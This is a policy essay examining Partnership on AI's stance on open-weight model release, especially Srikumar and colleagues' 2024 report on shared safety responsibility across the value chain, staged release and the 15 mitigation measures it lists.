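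President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration encouraged open-weight models and said that whether to release a model openly was fundamentally up to the developer. American companies were still publishing the weights of capable models in late 2026, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open in October.

### Europe, and the view of PAI's chief executive

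When the Partnership on AI (PAI) published its advice on the European Union's rules in November 2024, the EU had already passed its AI Act, and independent experts were drafting the law's code of practice for general-purpose models. PAI told policymakers to revise their guidance regularly, to cover more of the organisations involved than just the original provider, and to tailor the guidance to the model and the type of release. A research release that demonstrates a new technique, for example, needs fewer safeguards than a product that could affect millions of people.

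PAI did not repeat the marginal-risk test in this advice. The advice has checklists for different kinds of model and release, which makes it more like PAI's guidance for developers than its submission to NTIA. This may be because the Europeans had already decided to regulate and needed help with the details.

PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, took a different approach in public. In *AI Ph.D.s are flocking to Big Tech* (2024), which appeared in the same week as the open letter, she called the debate over whether open or closed models are safer "a distraction." She wanted more attention to open science, transparency and fair participation in AI development, and pointed out that an open model isn't necessarily transparent.

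Finlay is right that the labels "open" and "closed" leave out much of what matters. But a provider with a new frontier model still has to decide whether to publish the weights, and PAI treats that decision as important in its own guidance.

Finlay sounded more firmly in favour of openness that August, after NTIA published its findings. In *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (2024), she and Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, wrote that AI was "too important to be developed in secret" and urged the next administration to keep it open. They welcomed NTIA's support for open models and its plan to gather evidence, but did not mention that NTIA had kept the option of restricting weights, and they made no exception for frontier models. Srikumar is not an author of the article, and nothing in it indicates that she would have put the case so strongly.

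## Her 2024 report: degrees of openness and shared responsibility

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) is the fullest account of open models published under Srikumar's name. It appeared a month before Finlay and Surman's article and grew out of a workshop that PAI held on 11 April 2024 with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers share code. Participants discussed which safeguards suit the best open models and who should be responsible for them.

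The only part of the July report presented as the participants' agreed view is a chart headed "Initial Workshop Consensus," which assigns 15 safety measures to four kinds of organisation. Ten of its entries are question marks, for roles that merited more exploration. Srikumar and colleagues present the rest of the report largely as their own analysis. They thank more than two dozen experts who attended the workshop or reviewed the text, but don't claim that these experts endorsed it. Srikumar had two co-authors and PAI published the report, so it isn't purely her own view, but it is better evidence of that view than PAI's guidance or its unsigned submission to NTIA.

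In April, 12 days after the workshop, PAI also published a post called "Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models." A list of posts on PAI's web page *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has Thalia Khan's name beside it. The same list has Penelope Sosa's name beside the July report, which she did not write, so these may just be the people who uploaded the texts. Nothing in the list suggests that Srikumar wrote the April post.

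### Openness as a spectrum

Srikumar and colleagues place foundation models on a spectrum from closed to open. Closed models range from fully proprietary systems to those that outsiders can use through an interface. Open models range from those with only some components published to those with all their weights and training data published. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, but Srikumar and colleagues note that people consider OLMo and Pythia more open because they come with more components and fewer restrictions.

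This was a common view by then. Solaiman had published her scale the year before, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, wrote in July that several papers and workshops had challenged the simple division between open and closed models. It also noted that more of the major AI companies were releasing some models openly and keeping others closed.

A more open model isn't necessarily more dangerous. Pythia is more open than Llama 3 but much less capable, and someone who wants to misuse a model usually gains more from its weights than from its documentation. Srikumar and colleagues partly account for this by giving special importance to the weights, which allow deeper modification.

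The spectrum leads to what they call component-level release, in which a provider can share training data, the model's architecture, or tools for testing and improving its safety, with or without the weights. Researchers with the architecture and training data could look for biases and vulnerabilities while the provider withheld the weights. The provider of model B, for example, could publish its safety tests and show its training data to auditors before deciding whether to release the weights.

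Srikumar and colleagues cite Tiwari (2024), in *Policy Readout*, for this approach. Tiwari summarised a meeting of more than 40 experts, the Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in February 2024. Srikumar was one of three people who contributed reviews of the summary. It divides an AI system into six components and lists benefits and drawbacks of opening each one, including these:

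| Component | Benefit of openness | Drawback of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Others can reproduce and audit the work | It may expose trade secrets or help malicious users |
| Datasets | Others can look for bias | They may expose personal data or spread harmful content |
| Model weights | Others can test the model and adapt it to their language and culture | Others can alter or exploit the model |
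| Documentation | People can compare models and foresee misuse | It may reveal sensitive information or create false trust |
| Distribution, including licences and type of release | Developers can stage outside scrutiny and set acceptable uses | Strict terms may deter safety research |
| Guardrails, such as safety filters | The community can test and improve them | Attackers can learn how to get around them |

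The table usefully shows that developers have more to decide than whether to publish the weights, but it doesn't show which mistakes they can correct. A developer can replace misleading documentation but can't recall released weights or a released dataset full of personal details.

It also points to a risk in sharing safety tools, one of the options Srikumar and colleagues suggest. OpenAI has taken that risk with gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that checks content against a policy its user supplies. ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, praises such models as adaptable and transparent in *Open collaboration in action*, its account of a hackathon, but adds that they don't suit every context.

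Another reviewer of Tiwari's summary, Stefano Maffulli, came from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which rejects the spectrum. It favours a binary test, in which a system is open if it meets a set of criteria and closed if it doesn't. A binary test would work better for a law that exempts open systems, since officials need to know which systems qualify, while a spectrum is more helpful to a developer deciding what to publish.

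### From the developer to the value chain

The July report's larger proposal is to share responsibility for safety across the value chain, which includes everyone involved from the making of a model to its use. Besides the provider, Srikumar and her colleagues focus on three groups: model adapters, who fine-tune a model for new purposes; hosting services such as Hugging Face, which make it available; and application developers, who build products with it.

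Their main example is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Each group can do something different about them:

- Model providers can obtain training data responsibly and screen it for harmful content.
- Providers and adapters can add filters that stop a model from producing the images.
- Hosting services can enforce their rules against models that people have tailored for this purpose.
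- Application developers can detect the images and let users report them.
- Social media platforms can limit their spread.

None of these measures is enough alone. Someone who runs a model at home can avoid an application's filters but may still need a hosting service to find a suitable model and a platform to spread the images. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that specially adapted models and the people who distribute the images are better targets than new general-purpose models.

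The approach offers less protection when a harmful use doesn't depend on the rest of the chain. For example, someone who has downloaded a model and wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need an app store or a social network. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish such deliberate misuse from reckless use, which causes harm through ignorance or poor judgement. They think better products and documentation can reduce reckless use, while deliberate misuse may also require public safety measures, such as security protocols at biological laboratories.

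Some supporters of open models also had an interest in this approach, because it moves some attention away from the original developer. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* welcomed the July report and argued that policymakers often understand tightly integrated companies better than open collaboration. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, asked the US standards agency NIST to include the many actors in the value chain in its guidance on misuse. They are still right that a provider can't do what a hosting service or social media platform can.

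When actors share responsibility, each may assume another will deal with a risk. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this happens, and they recommend better communication between the actors. In a closed system, one company may do several of these jobs. They think this can simplify accountability, but that it also limits what outsiders can see and concentrates control.

### The 15 measures

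Srikumar and colleagues list ten measures to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. For each, they name the main actors and discuss the difficulties.

| Aim | Measure | Main actors | A limit they admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Choose and filter training data | Providers | Filtering is expensive and misses some harmful content |
| Prevent | Test for safety and misuse | Providers | Testers can't anticipate every misuse |
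| Prevent | Disclose AI-generated content | Providers, application developers | Users can run an open model without the watermark |
| Prevent | Give guidance and tools to developers | Providers | Providers can't ensure that others follow the guidance |
| Prevent | Publish a responsible AI licence | Providers | Licences are hard to enforce |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models | Hosting services | Review before upload may turn a host into a publisher |
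| Prevent | Add safeguards for particular uses | Adapters, application developers | Small organisations may struggle with the cost |
| Prevent | Stage the release | Providers | The weights may leak |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Providers | Others can modify the model |
| Prevent | Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers | Determined attackers may remove them |
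| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Providers, application developers | Providers see little of how people use open models |
| Detect | Set up channels for reporting incidents | Providers, hosting services, application developers | People must know about the channels and be willing to use them |
| Respond | Enforce rules against violators | Hosting services, application developers | Enforcement reaches uploaders better than downloaders |
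| Respond | Plan for incidents and for retiring models | Providers, hosting services | Providers can't shut down systems that others have built |
| Respond | Report on use and violations | Providers, hosting services, application developers | Monitoring use on people's own devices may be impossible |

Most of the measures on the list fall to providers, who are among the main actors for 12 of the 15 and the only main actor for seven. Adapters are a main actor for just one, although the appendix gives them a supporting role in seven others. This is a gap, because adapters can weaken a model's safeguards. Srikumar and her colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may need to pay closer attention to adapters as that part of the industry develops.

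The report acknowledges that some of the measures are weak. Usually only the rights owner or their agent can enforce a licence. A licence that bans harmful uses also conflicts with the open source custom of allowing any use, so it may drive people to less restricted models and reduce investment in the safest ones.

Watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI output, looked promising for images, audio and video in 2024, but no robust method existed for text from either open or closed models. A company that runs a model can add a watermark as the model produces text, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out that step.

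Fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, so Srikumar and colleagues want providers to invest in safeguards that are harder to remove, including "self-destructing models" that stop working when someone tampers with them. They say this research is at a fairly early stage.

In discussing these safeguards, they also make the surprising claim that a model's openness probably doesn't add to the risk of toxicity, bias or misuse in applications built on it. This is plausible for a bank's customer service chatbot, because the bank can add the same filters to an open or closed model. It doesn't apply to someone who runs the weights directly and doesn't want filters. Srikumar and colleagues recognise elsewhere in the July report that such a person can misuse an open model cheaply and without anyone monitoring it.

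In November 2024, within four months of Srikumar's report, the Partnership on AI reprinted all 15 of the report's measures almost word for word in its official checklist for open release of advanced models.

### Staged release without thresholds

Srikumar and colleagues describe staged release more concretely than PAI did in 2023. A provider would start with a few trusted partners, then add more researchers and developers, and finally open the model to everyone. At each stage it would restrict access, monitor the effects, and expand access only if the evidence of safety and effectiveness supported it. Thinking about the value chain would help the provider choose whom to involve. For instance, the provider of a medical model might include a company that plans to build the model into hospital software, because that company could find problems AI researchers would miss.

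They suggest this approach for models with "significant capability advancements or novel modalities." Including novel modalities, meaning new kinds of input or output such as video, goes beyond PAI's criteria for frontier models and might justify caution with a new kind of model even if it were not especially powerful. In the appendix, however, they repeat PAI's advice for frontier providers and mention only self-learning and the ability to act in the real world. Model B clearly falls under their suggestion in the main text, but not under their summary of PAI's advice, because it has neither feature.

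They acknowledge that people are still debating which models need staged release, and write that risk thresholds that might weigh against open release "are not yet articulated." They want researchers to identify which models need additional evaluation, what kinds of evaluation to use, and which results should "give model providers pause" before a release. That October, PAI and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, held a workshop on the state of evaluations and the obstacles to using them, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice*.

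Srikumar and colleagues accept that some test results should count against publishing a model's weights, but they concede that nobody has agreed which results those are. They admit this more clearly than PAI did in its 2023 guidance. A provider that follows their advice would know how to widen access but not at what point to stop widening it.

They compare the problem to the dispute over end-to-end encryption, which prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages. Critics argued that encryption would make abuse harder to detect, but studies found that companies can often deal with abuse without reading messages. The comparison is encouraging for applications and hosting services, which can respond to user reports. It is weaker for downloaded models, because a messaging company can suspend an account, while a model provider can't switch off someone else's copy.

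### Do the safeguards last?

Later evidence supports their doubts about safeguards inside open models. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers), Brooks (2025) accepts that people can undo an open model's refusals, "sometimes with trivial ease." This concession is more convincing because Brooks opposes keeping open models behind the frontier as a precaution.

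Providers should therefore judge a model mainly by what it can do without its safeguards. If a version fine-tuned to remove them gives an attacker little help, the provider can publish the weights with some confidence. If it gives a lot of help, the original model's good behaviour is not a strong reason to publish. Later fine-tuning may undo the additional safety training that Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open.

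In 2025, companies relied on other protections. Brooks reports that OpenAI approved the open release of gpt-oss partly because the model was less advanced than the best closed ones, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which it released two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested it might keep future models closed, citing new safety concerns. Both companies treated frontier models differently from other models, as PAI had advised, although they also had commercial reasons to do so.

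The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* calls for safeguards that are harder to remove, better preparation by society, and clear thresholds for open release. Srikumar and colleagues had asked for much the same in July 2024. The think tank also cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments.

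There is less evidence that hosting services will do their part. In 2024, GitHub asked for comments on a proposed rule about software for making disinformation and nonconsensual sexual images, while trying to protect valuable research. GitHub was thus willing to consider the kind of policy the July report recommends, but this doesn't show how many projects it removed or whether people uploaded them again. Hosting services could publish that information in the transparency reports that Srikumar and colleagues also recommend.

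### How openness can help safety

Srikumar later co-wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) with 19 others. The paper makes a more positive case for openness and reports on a second Columbia Convening, which brought more than 45 experts and practitioners to San Francisco in November 2024. Its authors came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mozilla, PAI and a range of research groups, so it is weaker evidence of Srikumar's own opinion than the July report.

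François and colleagues argue that openness can improve safety by letting outsiders examine models, allowing more people to fix problems, and bringing in the views of different cultures. They cite Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google DeepMind released to help researchers study what happens inside its open Gemma models. Another example is that some standard measures of how well a model detects harmful content require the probabilities behind its answers, which companies often don't provide through their interfaces. Developers who run their own models also avoid the risk that a provider will change the model without warning and disrupt their safety tools.

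These benefits take work, because many closed models come with content filters, while developers who use open models often have to find and combine their own. François and colleagues report that the available tools overlap and often don't work together, which raises costs. They also found too few safety tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound, and only limited defences against attacks on AI agents. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary by one of the organisers, adds that participants wanted stricter accountability standards and clearer ways to obtain redress for harm.

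Like Srikumar and colleagues in July 2024, François and colleagues think safety depends on the model, the rest of the system and how people use it. They mention speech-to-text tools that invented medical treatments when transcribing doctors' consultations. A hospital needs to test such a tool in its own setting, whether or not the weights are public.

François and colleagues focus on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little skill. They leave highly capable attacks on AI systems for a separate discussion and set aside most safety work during a model's initial training. Their evidence therefore supports opening many models and safety tools, but it does little to address the concern behind staged release, that a new frontier model may give skilled attackers a dangerous capability that nobody can take back.
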